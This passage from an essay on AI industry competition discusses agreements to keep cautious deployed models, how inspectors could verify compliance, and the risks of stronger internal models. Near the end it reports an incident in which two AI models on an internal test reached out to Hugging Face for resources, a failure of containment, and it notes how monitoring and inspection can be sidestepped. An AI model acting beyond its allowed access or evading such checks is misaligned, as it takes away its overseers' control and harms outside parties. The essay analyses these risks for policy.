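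The first objection is decisive if the aim is to preserve the split, because a developer can make one pretrained model bold or cautious by changing the penalty for risk in later training. Both versions would start with the same pretraining loss, so a firm could comply fully with a limit on perplexity and still sell the bold version. The limit might still slow the race and so reduce the pressure to cut corners. An agreement to preserve the split would have to cover finished products, for example by setting a maximum collision rate in an agreed set of staged hazards.

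Any agreement also needs enough members. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but warns that models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, will increasingly approach the frontier. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but Google, Meta, the United States and China were not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and none of their promises would stop a member from switching to a bold policy.

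Some critics doubt that the companies want binding rules. When OpenAI published an earlier set of policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for rules the AI industry likes and whose major donors include Brockman. A company can sincerely want limits on its rivals while opposing the particular laws that would apply to it.

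The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were moderately hopeful about intervention. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. With pragmatic safety measures in place, their average estimate was no longer above 10%. These are untested opinions, but they suggest that the pressure to compete could be outweighed.

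### Checking that developers comply

An agreement to sell only cautious policies makes cheating more profitable, because customers who prefer a bold product have nowhere else to go. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $200 million a year by secretly breaking the agreement, and inspectors would catch it with a probability of 25%. The penalty would have to exceed

$200 million / 0.25 = $800 million

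to make cheating unprofitable on average. If inspectors caught 80% of cheats, $250 million would be enough.

Inspectors need information that companies have good commercial reasons to hide. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, received extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

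METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own cautious policy can't check the evidence. The rival might still trust an inspector that worked inside every laboratory under the same terms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to what Anthropic's internal risk teams have.

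To verify the split, an inspector would have to confirm that customers are using the policy that passed the tests. This is fairly easy if the weights are fixed. The inspector calculates a cryptographic hash of the tested weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compares it with the hash of the deployed copy. But a developer can also make an agent bolder by changing its instructions, its permissions or the threshold at which it asks for help, so the inspector has to check those too. If a product keeps learning from its users, its hash changes with every update.

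### Stronger models inside the company

A developer can keep its promise to customers while using a different model internally. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. A release pause protects customers and the public from some risks, but does not by itself stop employees from using the models.

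A model can be stronger without being bolder. It may predict the forklift's position more accurately, and so collide less often under the same risk limit. A company may also withhold a model because it is expensive to run or because testing is unfinished. Anthropic's charts show how capable its internal models are, but not how heavily their training penalised risk.

Still, several of the restraints on products don't apply to internal use. The EU's directive covers products on the market, so it doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, although an outsider harmed by the model could sue on other grounds. Customers can't compare an internal model with a rival's. The company also gets the whole benefit of faster research, and it may accept more risk from a tool that its own experts supervise than from one it sells.

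The attack on Hugging Face shows that harm from internal use can spread beyond the company. The two models involved, one of them unreleased, were working on an internal test and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data that would help. The split depends on containing risky exploration, and in this case containment failed. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of training and testing, which by its own estimate uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. This makes the split more expensive to maintain, even if the product's performance stays the same.

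A small amount of internal use can create much of the total risk. If a company uses a bold internal model for 1% of its tasks and its cautious product for the rest, and each task done by the bold model is 100 times as likely to cause a disaster, then internal use accounts for about half of the company's risk. A regulator who tested only the product would miss that risk.

Anthropic's waiting period is one of the few restraints aimed at internal use, and its effect depends heavily on its length. If a better internal model arrives every 45 days, a 14-day wait leaves 31 days in which the newest model can help build its successor. With a 60-day wait, a newer model arrives before the current one can be used, so researchers would always work with a model at least one generation old. That would give evaluators time to study each model before it helped build another, but a rival without a waiting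 period could use its newest model immediately.
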